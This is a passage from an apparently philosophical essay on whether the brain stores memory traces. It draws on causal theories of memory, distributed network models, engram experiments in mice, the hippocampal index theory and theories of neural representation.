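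De Brigard relies here on James Woodward's interventionist theory, in which a cause is something one could in principle change in order to change its effect. Let E be the experience, R the later recollection and M the state of the brain in between. If R changes when an experimenter keeps E fixed and intervenes on M, then M is among the causes of R. Flexner and colleagues did this in 1963. They injected puromycin, which stops cells from making proteins, into the brains of trained mice and found that it impaired recent memories, while the comparison drugs did not.

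It is simpler to count the state of the brain between an experience and the memory of it as part of the memory's cause than to defend mnemic causation by adding conditions to Russell's law. Under the amended law, the past experience would cause the memory provided that nobody injects puromycin in the meantime, no tumour grows in the temporal lobe, and so on. The list of conditions would have no end, and every one would concern the state of the brain during that interval.

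Malcolm could also say that his account covers only successful remembering, so that Mary's failure is a separate matter. De Brigard doubts that anyone can separate success from failure. Suppose the boat had a red bow and rolled over to starboard. Al remembers the red bow but not which way the boat rolled. Bea remembers the red bow but thinks the boat rolled to port. Cory remembers that the boat rolled to starboard but thinks the bow was purple. Each of them succeeds in part, so whatever explains the mistakes should help explain the successes too.

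This is a convincing argument for a process in the brain, but a weaker one for a separate trace of each event. Recall may depend on the process only in the way Bergson's coat depends on the nail it hangs from. To identify the trace of the capsizing, an experimenter would have to change what Mary remembers about the boat without affecting her other memories of that day. De Brigard thought in 2020 that neuroscientists were still far from finding a trace that specific.

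Some philosophers still think traces are dispensable. Bensusan (2025), in *When remembering gets it wrong*, describes retrieval with the formula

y = f(x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ),

where y is what a person retrieves, the x's are things retained, and the a's are "addends", the events and information that have arrived since. The formula has the merit of making recall depend on much more than a single record. But Bensusan's own examples of retention include DNA, ink on paper and the growth of tree trunks, which are all lasting physical changes. If a brain retains something in the same way, and this helps to cause recall, then it has a trace in the sense that matters here, even if the trace isn't a faithful copy of anything.

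### One network, many events

In Malcolm's description, a memory trace must cause the recollection, keep the content of the experience unchanged, and share its structure. The interventionist argument does not establish that a trace meets the last two requirements. Neuroscientists also don't agree on what traces carry. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Engrams reconsidered*, observes that neuroscientists can now label and reactivate the cells that were active during learning, but have no theory of what information, if any, these cells carry.

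Many philosophers who believe in traces have given up the idea of a separate record for each event. They follow John Sutton, who argued in 1998 that the brain stores memories in the strengths of the connections among neurons, and that many memories share the same connections. Such traces are called distributed. A simple network can show how they work. Suppose that each event has a cue x, such as the place where it happened, and details y, and that both are lists of numbers. The network stores m events by adding them all into one table of connection strengths:

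W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + y_m x_mᵀ

Each term is itself a table, made by multiplying every number in y by every number in x. If all the cues have length 1, presenting the first cue gives

Wx₁ = y₁ + (x₂·x₁)y₂ + … + (x_m·x₁)y_m

where x₂·x₁ measures the similarity of two cues and is 0 if they have nothing in common. The network therefore returns the details of the first event, mixed with details of other events in proportion to the similarity of their cues.

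Robins argues that distributed traces undermine the causal theory. She imagines a woman whose memory of a recent party consists of links between "party", "birthday", "wine" and "restaurant". At first, the woman recalls the party correctly by following the strongest links from "party". Then she drinks wine at a gallery opening and goes to a restaurant for a work dinner, and the links change. The link between "party" and "wine" would have been strong anyway, because she often drinks wine at parties. Even if she remembers the wine correctly, nobody could tell which party the memory came from. The causal theory requires that source to be identifiable, because only the history of Kent's account distinguishes remembering the accident from hearing about it again. Robins concludes that philosophers must give up either distributed traces or the causal theory.

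Even if nobody can detect an event's separate influence, it doesn't follow that the event has none. If somebody pays £50 into a bank account, no particular pounds in the balance are those fifty, but the balance is £50 higher because of the payment. Similarly, the table W would lack exactly the term y₁x₁ᵀ if the first event had not happened, although nobody could recover that term from W alone. Martin and Deutscher also allowed an experience to count as a cause of the recollection even if something else would have produced the same result without it.

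How much the events blend depends on the cues. In a network with n = 10,000 input units and random cues, the similarity of two cues is typically about 1/√n, or 0.01. If each detail is a yes-or-no answer coded as 1 or −1, the interference after m events is about √(m/n) times the size of the correct answer. After 100 events, the interference is about a tenth the size of the correct answer, and the network still reproduces the details almost perfectly. After 10,000 events, it is about as large as the correct answer. Memories can therefore share all their connections and remain distinct, as long as their cues differ enough. The network that Robins describes blends events quickly because every party uses the same unit for "party".

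She is right, though, that overlapping storage removes the sharp line between remembering and relearning. If Kent's accident left a faint effect on his connections and Gray's story left a strong one, both helped produce Kent's account.

Sutton and Windhorst describe a harder case for the causal theory. A witness sees a green car crash in poor light and remembers the car as blue. Someone she trusts tells her it was green, and from then on she remembers it as green. Her memory became accurate only when its colour came from testimony instead of from what she saw. They suggest that Martin and Deutscher might have to give up one of their requirements for remembering, either accuracy or an unbroken chain of traces. A causal theorist could avoid the choice by judging each detail separately and saying that the witness remembers the crash but learned the colour from someone else.

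### Traces without content

Daniel Hutto and Anco Peeters argued in 2018 that traces have no content at all. They are radical enactivists, who hold that most of what minds do is interact with the world without representing it. In *Wittgenstein's Razor*, Moyal-Sharrock (2013) finds much the same outlook in Wittgenstein, and lists engrams among the things philosophers have wrongly given the role that belongs to action. According to Michaelian and Sant'Anna's *Memory without content?*, Hutto and Peeters think an experience strengthens the connections between parts of the brain that are active together, and a suitable cue later reactivates them in roughly the same pattern. In between, there is only a disposition to react in that way.

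Hutto reserves the word "content" for what can be true or false, and he doubts that anyone can explain in natural terms how a state acquires it without language. Hutto and Peeters even deny that a notebook stores content when a forgetful man writes an address in it, but few people would conclude that the notebook only selects an address kept somewhere else. A memory trace could likewise lack content in this sense and still determine every detail that the person later recalls, so a trace without content does not necessarily just select something kept elsewhere.

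The minimal traces that Markus Werning proposed in 2020 come closer to selection. Werning thinks remembering requires a causal link to a particular past experience, but that the link carries very little information and represents nothing. The brain combines this information with general knowledge to construct a likely scene, much as it constructs a view of the present from incomplete visual signals.

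Information theory sets a limit to how little a trace can carry. Let X be the details of an event, T the trace, R the person's later report, and K everything else the person has to go on, including general knowledge and the cue. If the event can affect the report only through the trace, then

I(X; R | K) ≤ I(X; T | K).

Setting aside what K supplies, the report can't carry more information about the event than the trace does. People can infer from general knowledge that a birthday party had a cake, but not that somebody dropped it. If they reliably recall such details, the trace must vary with those details, whether or not it has content in Hutto's sense.

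Michaelian and Sant'Anna ask which theories of memory are compatible with contentless traces. The original causal theory is not, because it requires content to pass from the experience through the trace to the recollection. Denis Perrin's newer version is compatible with them. Perrin imagines two copies of the same jigsaw puzzle. Someone who has completed one will complete the other faster, even though no pieces move between them. Similarly, perceiving an event might help the brain represent it again later without passing on any part of the first representation. Perrin argues that distributed traces must work this way, because connection strengths amount only to a disposition to produce a representation, and a disposition doesn't store content.

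But a gramophone record is also disposed to produce certain music, because of the shape of its groove. The table W is disposed to return y₁ when it receives x₁, and anyone who has the table and the cue can calculate y₁. Whether that amounts to content depends on general theories of content, and the fact that W is distributed doesn't settle it.

The jigsaw comparison also depends on there already being a store, since the second box holds the whole picture in pieces. If its pieces could make several different pictures, practice would also have to determine which picture they made. Michaelian and Sant'Anna suggest that Perrin could say the brain makes the pieces afresh, by reactivating the areas that were active during the experience. But those areas must be able to make the right pieces, and something must still determine which pieces they make.

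Michaelian's own theory is postcausal, which means that it gives up the causal requirement altogether. He holds that remembering is a reliable kind of imagining, and that a person can remember an event even if the experience of it contributed nothing to the recollection. He had assumed that the brain constructs memories out of stored content. With Sant'Anna, he now argues that the theory doesn't need this assumption, and restates two arguments for it in terms of dispositions:

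1. Many experiences shape the same disposition, so a causal connection with an event is not sufficient for remembering that event in particular.
2. The experience of an event may contribute a great deal to the disposition or very little, while the process of construction stays the same. It could therefore contribute nothing, and the person would still be remembering.

The first argument raises a real difficulty about common kinds of events, but the second doesn't follow. The printer's job is the same whether a translator did most of the work on a book or very little, but someone who did none of it isn't one of the translators. There is also the practical objection that a person who received no information about an event by any route could get its unpredictable details right only by luck.

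Michaelian and Sant'Anna acknowledge a further problem for theories without stored content. A man remembers that it has been sunny all week, infers that it will be sunny today, and leaves his umbrella at home. Michaelian used this example in 2016 to argue that the memory must store information, because it affects the man's behaviour through his reasoning. A defender of the new theory can answer that only the retrieved memory needs content. The brain starts with a contentful experience, keeps a contentless disposition, and constructs a contentful memory when a cue arrives. This seems enough to explain the umbrella example, since the man reasons only after he has recalled the sunshine. But Michaelian and Sant'Anna grant that nobody has yet shown how such theories can account for everything that memory contributes to thought and behaviour.

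Neumann (2023), in *The Hard Problem of Content and Why We Should Solve It*, argues that memory traces have content. She claims that the brain sorts its input into categories, that this requires representing an apple, for example, as an apple, and that representing something as an apple is having content. Some of her evidence comes from infants who can't yet speak. Infants look longer at a new picture than at one they remember. Six- and twelve-month-olds normally lose this preference within a day, and eighteen-month-olds within a week. In 2014 Rachel Barr and colleagues paired the pictures with a puppet show, which infants remember for longer, and the preference lasted longer than these limits in all three age groups. Neumann infers that the infants stored the two experiences as related, and therefore that their memory traces had content.

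The result doesn't require that. Two groups of neurons can strengthen their connection because they were active at about the same time, even if neither represents the other or the relation between them. She also cites people with brain damage who recognise animals but not fruit, and infers that the damaged area stored the missing category. The damage may instead have cut off access to that category.

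Her argument from flexibility is better. Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices by reacting to its sensors in simple ways, without an inner model of the rooms. It could not switch to collecting glass bottles unless somebody reprogrammed it. A woman who has seen a rabbit eating dandelions can use the memory to feed the rabbit, describe it to a neighbour or protect her flower beds. These uses require content that isn't tied to one reaction, but she needs that content only when she remembers the rabbit. A computer can use a three-bit address to send the same picture to a screen or a printer, though the address doesn't contain the picture. So the flexible use of a memory doesn't show that the trace had content.

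### A store inside the brain

A contentless trace that triggers reconstruction is much like the three-bit address in the eight-picture machine, because it leads to a scene with far more detail than the trace specifies. But the store here is the rest of the brain, with its general knowledge of boats, parties and faces, whereas Bergson's was the past itself. This store can change, and memories that depend on it should change too. If a woman used to go to parties with balloons and now goes to dinners with wine, wine should gradually appear in her memories of the earlier parties.

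Psychologists have found distortions that fit this prediction. Sutton and Windhorst cite work by Michael Ross and colleagues, who found that people tend to remember their past selves as similar to their present ones when they value consistency, and to exaggerate the difference when they value improvement. Bergson would have to say that these errors, like his own mistakes over Prendergast, arise when a pure memory becomes an image.

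The machine already held the eight pictures, but the brain had no record of an afternoon before it happened. The trace must therefore work like the address that built a face from stored parts, and it must specify more when the event is less predictable. Someone who hears the name Prendergast for the first time already knows every letter in it, but not their order. Picking eleven letters from an alphabet of 26 takes 11 × log₂ 26, or about 52 bits. A brain that knows the patterns names follow can use fewer. But if it has only the alphabet to draw on, a trace that reliably leads to all eleven letters must spell out the name in some form.

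## Engram experiments and the hippocampal index

Since 2012, neuroscientists have been able to mark the cells that are active while a mouse learns something, called engram cells, and make them fire again days later. This lets them intervene between an experience and its recall far more precisely than they could by injecting puromycin.

### Switching a memory on

The first experiments concerned the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that people need in order to form new memories of events. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, worked on a part of it called the dentate gyrus, where only 2–4% of the cells become active in any one place. Their method has four steps:

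1. A gene called c-fos switches on in neurons that have just been very active. The researchers used mice in which these neurons also make a protein called tTA.
2. They injected a virus carrying the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, which makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it. This gene works only if tTA attaches to it.
3. An antibiotic in the food stops tTA from attaching. The researchers withdrew the antibiotic before training and restored it afterwards, so they tagged only cells that were active in between.
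4. They shone blue light through an optical fibre in the brain, and the tagged cells fired.

Other proteins silence a neuron when light reaches it, so researchers can also switch tagged cells off.

Mice freeze when they are frightened. Twelve mice spent five days getting used to a harmless chamber and hardly froze there, whether or not researchers shone light into their brains. The mice then received foot shocks in a different chamber while the researchers tagged the active cells so that light could reactivate them. Back in the harmless chamber, the mice froze about 15% of the time with the light on and much less with it off. Freezing with the light on rose to about 25% when the researchers shortened the tagging period, which left fewer irrelevant cells tagged, and to about 35% when they lit both sides of the brain. Mice that return to the place where they were shocked typically freeze about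 60% of the time.

Light had no such effect on twelve mice that received the same treatment without shocks, or on twelve whose tagged cells made a fluorescent protein but no channelrhodopsin. In five more mice, the researchers tagged the cells active in a third chamber and later shocked the mice elsewhere without tagging the cells active then. These mice also had a fear memory, but shining light on the cells tagged in the third chamber did not bring it back.

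Both the containment and selection theories predict these results. On the containment view, the tagged cells carry the memory, while on the selection view, activating them is like writing an address into a machine, which makes the right picture appear. Liu and colleagues think the dentate cells represent only the chamber and that the fear depends on a second trace in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* describes the same possibility, in which the light sets off amygdala cells that store the link between chamber and shock. The dentate cells would then select the fear without containing it.

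Freezing is also a crude measure, because it shows that a mouse is afraid but not whether the mouse recalls the floor, smell or sound of the chamber.

### A fear of the wrong place

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, tagged the dentate cells that were active while mice explored chamber A. The next day they gave the mice shocks in chamber B while light reactivated the cells from A. Eight mice treated this way later froze in A, where they had never received a shock, but not in an unfamiliar chamber, C. In a second version, eleven mice explored both A and C before the shocks, and the researchers again reactivated only the cells from A. These mice also came to fear A but not C. Twelve mice without channelrhodopsin and nine that received no light during the shocks did not develop this fear.

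The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. About 30% of the active cells there were the same in two different chambers, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. We would expect this failure if the cells work as addresses, since addresses that share many digits are easy to confuse. Ramirez and colleagues suggest instead that CA1 relies more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active.

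Both views predict the false fear. If the dentate cells contain a memory of A, the shock attaches fear to that memory, and if they only select it, the shock attaches fear to whatever they select. A substitution test could distinguish the views, and Roger Redondo and colleagues came close to one in 2014. They tagged either dentate or amygdala cells while mice learned to fear a place, and later lit the same cells while the mice had a rewarding experience. Afterwards, mice that had avoided light on their dentate cells sought it out, but light on the amygdala cells did not change from unpleasant to pleasant. The dentate cells therefore behaved like an address in a store whose contents had changed, at least for emotion. They may still have contained details of the place. The second training may also have altered their connections, so the state may not have stayed the same while the store changed.

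### Recall after amnesia

In 2015 the same laboratory, which Susumu Tonegawa directs at MIT, applied the method to amnesia. The researchers gave mice shocks, tagged the active dentate cells, and immediately injected either salt water or anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. A day later, the mice that had received anisomycin froze much less than the others in the chamber where they had been shocked. The day after that, in a different chamber, blue light made both groups freeze equally. On the third day, without light, the amnesia persisted. The researchers obtained similar results with another drug, with cells in CA1 and the amygdala, and eight days after training.

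Learning normally strengthens synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another. In mice without the drug, the tagged cells received stronger signals than their neighbours, but in the amnesic mice there was no difference. In both groups, however, tagged dentate cells were more likely to connect with tagged cells in the next region of the hippocampus than with untagged ones. The researchers proposed that this pattern of connections holds the memory, and that stronger synapses let ordinary cues trigger recall.

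Many neuroscientists had identified memories with strengthened synapses. A containment theorist who shared that view would have predicted that light would not make the amnesic mice recall. A selection theorist would have predicted recall, because the drug might only have blocked access to the content. The result supports Bergson's point that a failure of recall does not prove a memory is lost. It also raises the possibility that puromycin, in the 1963 experiment, blocked access to memories without destroying them.

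But a containment theorist who locates the memory in the pattern of connections would also have predicted recall, and can say what survived and where. When the researchers suppressed activity in CA1 during training, shining light on the tagged dentate cells later produced no fear. These mice had been shocked just as the others had, and the shock was equally part of their past, so Bergson would have to say that they lacked a motor frame for it.

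Ordinary forgetting can also be a failure of access. Young mice, like young children, soon forget what happens to them. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers gave mice shocks at 17 days old and tagged their dentate cells. At 63 days, shining light on these cells made the shocked mice freeze, but not mice that had been in the same chamber without shocks.

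### A smell the mice had never met

In all these experiments the mice received real shocks. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) removed even the shock in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*. They used the sense of smell because each type of smell receptor sends its signals to its own small clusters of nerve endings in the brain. Acetophenone, which smells of cherry blossom, activates a cluster called M72 and some others, while carvone, which smells of caraway, does not activate M72.

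The researchers first replaced only the smell. They lit M72 for ten seconds, gave a shock in the last second, and repeated this ten times with each of 18 mice. When the mice later had a choice between the two smells, they avoided acetophenone. Mice that had received the light and the shock at separate times did not learn to avoid it. The researchers then also replaced the shock, using light on nerve fibres that normally carry signals about unpleasant events to the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward and aversion. Twelve mice that received this light together with light on M72 also avoided acetophenone. Another ten mice came to prefer acetophenone when the researchers instead lit fibres that carry signals about reward. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* reports a similar preference after researchers paired light on a related cluster with real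 food.

Vetere and colleagues compared the implanted memory with a natural one by counting recently active cells in 18 brain regions. The counts were similar (a correlation of 0.77), but they were just as similar (0.80) in mice that had received only the smell or only the light on M72 and had learned nothing. The match therefore mainly shows that the light had much the same effect as the smell. Suppressing activity in one part of the amygdala gave better evidence, because it stopped the mice from acting on either kind of memory.

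A containment theorist would predict that the implant works, since the right change in the brain should be enough however it came about. A selection theorist who places the store in brain tissue would predict the same, because the light can alter that tissue. The result is a problem only for the view that recall reaches the actual past. When a mouse avoids acetophenone because a shock once followed it, Bergson can say that its brain has selected a past event. The mice with the implanted memory behaved the same way, but they had never experienced that smell or that shock. A lasting change in the brain was enough to produce their avoidance, which suggests that it is enough in the ordinary case too.

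Bergson could reply that the mice did have an experience, which pure memory preserved. The light activated cells that acetophenone normally activates, so perhaps the mice seemed to smell something and then felt bad. But that smell would have come neither from the world nor from an earlier smell, so brain activity must have produced it. The reply would therefore defend his theory of memory but contradict his theory of perception.

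His better reply is that avoiding a smell isn't recollection. Bergson agreed that the body stores habits, and a conditioned mouse may be more like a pupil reciting a poem than one remembering her third reading of it. Nobody knows whether any of these mice recalled a particular occasion. The reply is fair, and it also applies to the shock experiments.

It doesn't help with people, who can say what they remember. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people written accounts of four childhood events, all supposedly from a relative. One of the events, getting lost in a shopping mall, had never happened. About a quarter of the participants remembered it at least in part, and a 2023 replication with 123 people found a rate of 35%. Bergson could say that these people combined real memories of malls and of being afraid, but, as with hallucinated faces, the arrangement did not come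 from the past.

### The hippocampal index

If the dentate cells work as addresses, they need a store. In 1986 Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed that the store is the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and that the hippocampus holds an index to it. According to their theory, memory works like this:

1. An event activates cells in many parts of the cortex, some for its sights, some for its sounds and so on.
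2. These cells send signals to the hippocampus, where a small group of cells becomes active. The connections between this group and the active cortical cells grow stronger.
3. Later, a fragment of the event, such as a voice, activates some of the same cortical cells.
4. Their signals reactivate the group in the hippocampus.
5. The group sends signals back to the cortex and reactivates the rest of the original pattern.

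*The neurobiological foundation of memory retrieval* (Frankland, Josselyn and Köhler, 2019) uses the old term "ecphory" for this interaction between a cue and a stored trace.

A small extension of the earlier network model shows why an index is useful. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the cortical patterns of different events, and h₁, h₂ and so on their hippocampal patterns. The connections from the hippocampus back to the cortex are

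D = c₁h₁ᵀ + c₂h₂ᵀ + …

and when the hippocampal pattern for the first event becomes active, the cortex receives

Dh₁ = (h₁·h₁)c₁ + (h₂·h₁)c₂ + …

Suppose each event activates 20 hippocampal cells chosen at random from 1,000. Then h₁·h₁ is 20, while h₂·h₁, the number of cells that two events share, averages 0.4. The cortex then recovers the first event with little interference from any other, even if the two events were nearly identical parties. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 cells from 1,000, so the brain would not run out of addresses. The addresses can also be arbitrary, because h₁ need not resemble c₁.

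The cortical cells supply the parts of the event, such as the colours and sounds, and the connections in D record which parts went together on that occasion. If someone learns the name Prendergast, the connections record its sequence of sounds. The hippocampal pattern therefore does not carry the content of the event, and without the connections it would be like the address 101 in a machine with an empty store.

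The hippocampal index theory is a selection theory in which the selection happens inside the brain. On this theory, the hippocampus contains only an address, which it uses to select content stored elsewhere in the brain, so the brain as a whole, including its connections, contains both the address and the content. Evidence for the index is therefore evidence against Bergson, whose theory requires the brain to select from something outside it, and against the view that the hippocampus contains complete memories.

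The brain may eventually stop needing the index. Geerse's *Semanticizing the brain* describes a widely held view that index cells keep firing during sleep and reactivate cortical cells, which gradually form lasting connections with one another. Old memories would then depend on the hippocampus much less than recent ones do. This would help explain why brain injuries often erase memories of recent years but spare older ones, a pattern that Bergson's motor frame could not explain.

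The index also changes with time. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review, cites Ko and colleagues' finding that a mouse's memory of a particular place becomes more general as new neurons, which grow in the dentate gyrus throughout life, join the circuit. When the researchers prevented these neurons from growing, the memory stayed precise. If the index were only an address for a finished record, damage to it should make recall fail or produce the wrong record. A gradual loss of detail makes more sense if the circuit specifies the parts of an event.

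### Silenced cells and barcodes

Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues tested the last step of the theory in 2014. They tagged cells throughout the brain that were active while mice learned to fear a chamber. The tag was a protein that silences a cell under light. When they later returned the mice to the chamber and silenced the tagged cells in CA1, the mice froze less, and the cells in the cortex and amygdala that had been active during learning did not become active again. Most regions were as active overall as before, but different cells were active.

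This is good evidence that the hippocampus helps to reinstate the original pattern in the rest of the brain, but not that it does so using an address. If the hippocampus held a full copy of the event and sent it to the cortex, silencing the copy would have the same effect. To tell an address from a copy, researchers need to know whether similar events have similar patterns.

Selmaan Chettih and colleagues reported in 2024 that each time a black-capped chickadee hid a seed, a few cells in its hippocampus fired briefly in a combination specific to that event. The researchers called these combinations barcodes. The same barcode returned when the bird retrieved that seed. Barcodes for two neighbouring hiding places were no more alike than barcodes for distant ones, although the birds' place cells, which fire when an animal is in a certain location, responded similarly at neighbouring sites. This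 suggests that the barcodes are arbitrary addresses, since copies of the events should have reflected how close the sites were.

But the same hippocampal cells took part in both the barcodes and the place code, so the hippocampus doesn't seem to hold only addresses. In a computer model that Ching Fang and colleagues published in 2025, barcodes keep memories of nearby sites apart, while the place code lets the network find a memory from a location that is only close to the right one. This may explain why a brain would combine the two. Chettih and colleagues did not switch the barcodes on or off, so their recordings don't show whether a barcode makes the bird remember anything.

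Researchers have found something similar in people. In 2023 Luca Kolibius and colleagues reported on 30 patients with electrodes in their brains who learned to associate pictures with one another. Some hippocampal cells fired both when a patient learned a particular combination and when the patient remembered it, but did not respond to the individual pictures in general. Other cells in the temporal lobe respond to one person or thing wherever it appears. Geerse recounts the best-known case, a cell that fired for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for her written name. The photographs and the name look nothing alike, so the cell wasn't copying either of them. It could still belong to a group of cells that serves as an address for what the patient knew about her.

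### Penfield's patients

For decades, the best-known evidence that the human brain stores complete records came from the Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. Before removing tissue causing epilepsy, he touched the exposed brains of conscious patients with an electrode to find out what each spot did. Some heard an orchestra or a familiar voice, or saw a scene that seemed to come from their childhood. Penfield concluded that the brain keeps a permanent record of everything a person has paid attention to, much as Bergson thought pure memory does.

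The reports are weak evidence for this. Only 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes Penfield stimulated had such experiences. Many of the experiences were vague or dreamlike, and he could seldom check whether the events had happened. Stimulating the same spot again could produce a different experience, and more than one spot could produce the same experience. By contrast, the blind woman with electrodes in her visual cortex saw spots of light that depended on which electrodes the researchers used.

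Penfield also sometimes removed the tissue he had stimulated, and the patient could still remember the scene. This crude removal test shows that the tissue did not hold the only record. The tissue may have selected a record elsewhere in the brain, as Penfield came to think. But if the scenes were partly imaginary, there may have been no complete record to select.

### Cells, synapses or molecules

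The experiments with light switch whole cells on or off, so they do not show which part of the tissue carries a memory. One of two difficulties Mace separates, which she calls vehicle indefinity, is that nobody knows where a vehicle begins and ends, so the researchers' equipment usually sets the boundary. For example, mice froze more than twice as much when Liu and colleagues lit both sides of the brain as when the researchers lit one side. The light may have reached more of a single vehicle, or two vehicles that do the same job, and we can't tell which from the amount of freezing.

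The other difficulty, vehicle disjunctivism, is that several candidates for the vehicle remain. Light makes a cell fire, but it also makes the cell's synapses pass on signals and changes its chemistry, so the result could depend on any of these. Mace argues that comparing different methods, which is how scientists would normally hope to settle such a question, fails for vehicles because researchers can't tell whether they have found the same vehicle twice until they know what makes it the same. She suggests being pragmatic about vehicles instead of expecting to discover them as they naturally exist in the brain.

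The evidence for each candidate is mixed. A set of cells can't fully explain a memory, because the rhythm of stimulation also matters. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports that twenty flashes a second bring back a memory through the dentate gyrus, but four a second work better in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex. The amnesia experiment pointed to the pattern of connections. But in 2025 Marco Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct another hippocampal pathway, from CA3 to CA1, and found that cells active during learning had no strong preference for connecting with one another. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* mentions evidence for molecules from experiments in which researchers transferred a memory between sea slugs by injecting RNA, but that memory was a stronger reflex, not a record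 of a particular event.

Mace may be too pessimistic, since anisomycin did separate two of the candidates by preventing synapses from strengthening while leaving the pattern of connections in place. But the uncertainty affects the substitution test, since the cells in Redondo's experiment stayed the same while their synapses probably changed. The uncertainty does not help Bergson, because the cells, synapses and molecules are all in the brain.

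### Maps and rhythms

Petit uses the research on the hippocampus to attack Bergson's theory of memory. Bergson held that the brain, as a physical thing, can contain only what is physically inside it, so it cannot contain a past event. Petit replies that a brain state can be related to an event closely enough to identify it among all others without being a mental image of it. An index is a state of this kind, and Petit thinks Bergson never considered the possibility.

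Petit draws his evidence mainly from place cells and grid cells. John O'Keefe discovered place cells in rats in 1971, and May-Britt and Edvard Moser later found grid cells in the region that supplies the hippocampus with most of its input. As a rat crosses a box, each grid cell fires at points that form a pattern of equilateral triangles over the floor. When researchers change the box from a square to a circle, many place cells change where they fire. Petit suggests that this could help an animal separate its memories of similar events that happened in different places. If so, space helps to distinguish memories, whereas Bergson wanted to keep pure memory free of anything spatial.

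Place cells also fire in a sequence that preserves the order of places along the rat's path. The rat's hippocampus has a rhythm of 7 to 12 cycles per second, and each place cell fires a little earlier in the cycle as the rat moves through the part of the box where that cell is active. Within a single cycle, which lasts about a tenth of a second, the cells for several successive places therefore fire in the order in which the rat visited them. This is a good answer to Trumbull's claim that the brain could encode an experience only as a static snapshot. The sequence also compresses a run that took seconds into a time short enough for the synaptic changes that link one cell to the next.

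Petit concedes two points to Bergson. First, a map in the brain seems to need someone to read it. This is the problem of the inner spectator again, but a place cell can influence the next cell without a spectator. Second, neuroscientists who began by looking for maps now also study rhythms, which agrees with Bergson's advice to think about the mind in terms of time. But a clock can measure these rhythms, and Bergson distinguished clock time from the time people experience.

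Petit concludes that saying the brain stores memories just means that neurons active during an event can become active again when someone recalls it. A selection theorist could accept this definition, and even Bergson could if the past were what made the cells fire again. The definition leaves out the lasting change that lets a cue reactivate those neurons and not others. The amnesia experiment is stronger evidence for storage than place cells are, because the researchers found a difference in connections that persisted when the mice could not remember.

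## When a correlation makes a state a representation

Neuroscientists say that place cells represent places. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* points out that the firing of these cells also correlates with the direction in which a rat is about to turn, but neuroscientists don't usually say that the cells represent the turn. Philosophers have four main proposals about what could justify treating only the first correlation as representation. The proposals differ on whether an index has content. If it does, its content might be the item it leads to or only the item's address.

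### A neuron that fires to faces

Some neurons in a monkey's temporal lobe fire much more to faces than to other things. Heemskerk describes how Le Chang and Doris Tsao worked out in 2017 what these cells respond to. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and reduced the differences among the faces to 50 numbers. Half the numbers described shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and half described appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. Chang and Tsao then showed monkeys artificial faces with random values of these numbers. A cell's response r roughly followed the rule

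r = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₅₀f₅₀

where the f's describe the face and the a's are the cell's sensitivities. A typical cell was sensitive to about six of the 50 numbers. Many different faces therefore produce the same response in any one cell, but from about 200 cells together the researchers could reconstruct the face that a monkey was looking at.

Suppose one of these cells also fires when the monkey sees a wall socket whose holes are arranged like two eyes and a mouth. If the cell represents faces, its response to the socket is a mistake, and a theory of content should explain why.

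### Reliable covariation

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under this proposal, a cell that reliably fires in response to both faces and face-like sockets would represent "face or face-like socket", so its response to a socket would be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It is serious because things that represent, such as maps and sentences, can be wrong.

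A defender could allow exceptions and say that the cell represents faces if a face is present most of the time when it fires. Suppose that it fires to 95% of faces and 2% of other things. In a troop where one glance in ten falls on a face,

P(face | cell fires) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.84.

If the monkey wanders off alone and only one glance in a thousand falls on a face, the figure drops below 5%. The cell would then stop representing faces, even though the cell itself had not changed.

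Jerry Fodor suggested in the 1980s that the cell's response to the socket is a mistake because it depends on the cell's response to faces. Sockets make the cell fire only because faces do, and faces would still make it fire if sockets didn't. This explains the error, but faces also make the cell fire only because they produce a certain pattern of light and dark on the retina. By the same reasoning, the cell would represent that pattern, and since the socket produces it too, the response to the socket would not be a mistake.

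If covariation is enough for a state to have content, an index easily qualifies. A chickadee's barcode covaries with the seed the bird hid and, if it works as an index, also with the stored record it reactivates. Covariation gives no reason to think the barcode represents one rather than the other.

### Biological function

On the second proposal, a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. A heart, for example, pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Similarly, if face cells helped monkeys to survive and breed because they responded to other monkeys' faces, then a face cell that fires in response to a socket still represents a face, and so misrepresents the socket.

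A state's function often leaves several candidates for what the state represents. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, gives the example of a toad that snaps at prey. Karen Neander holds that the state that triggers the snap represents a moving wormlike stimulus, because that is what the toad's visual system can detect. Nicholas Shea holds that it represents a nutritious flying object, because snapping at such objects fed the toad's ancestors. If someone drags a strip of cardboard past the toad, its state is correct according to Neander and mistaken according to Shea. Similarly, the face cell's function might be to respond to faces, to other monkeys, or to a certain arrangement of shapes.

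If a state's content depends on its function, nobody can discover that content by examining the state alone. Two cells in exactly the same condition could have different contents because of their histories, just as Oscar and his double on Twin Earth have different thoughts. A containment theorist can still say that the cell carries its content, but only in the way that a coin carries its value, which depends on facts outside the coin.

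An index plausibly has the function of retrieving the record of one event. It malfunctions if it retrieves a different one, so it has content, which is the item it addresses. But this content is very thin, because the index, like a library call number, identifies the item without describing it.

### Structural resemblance

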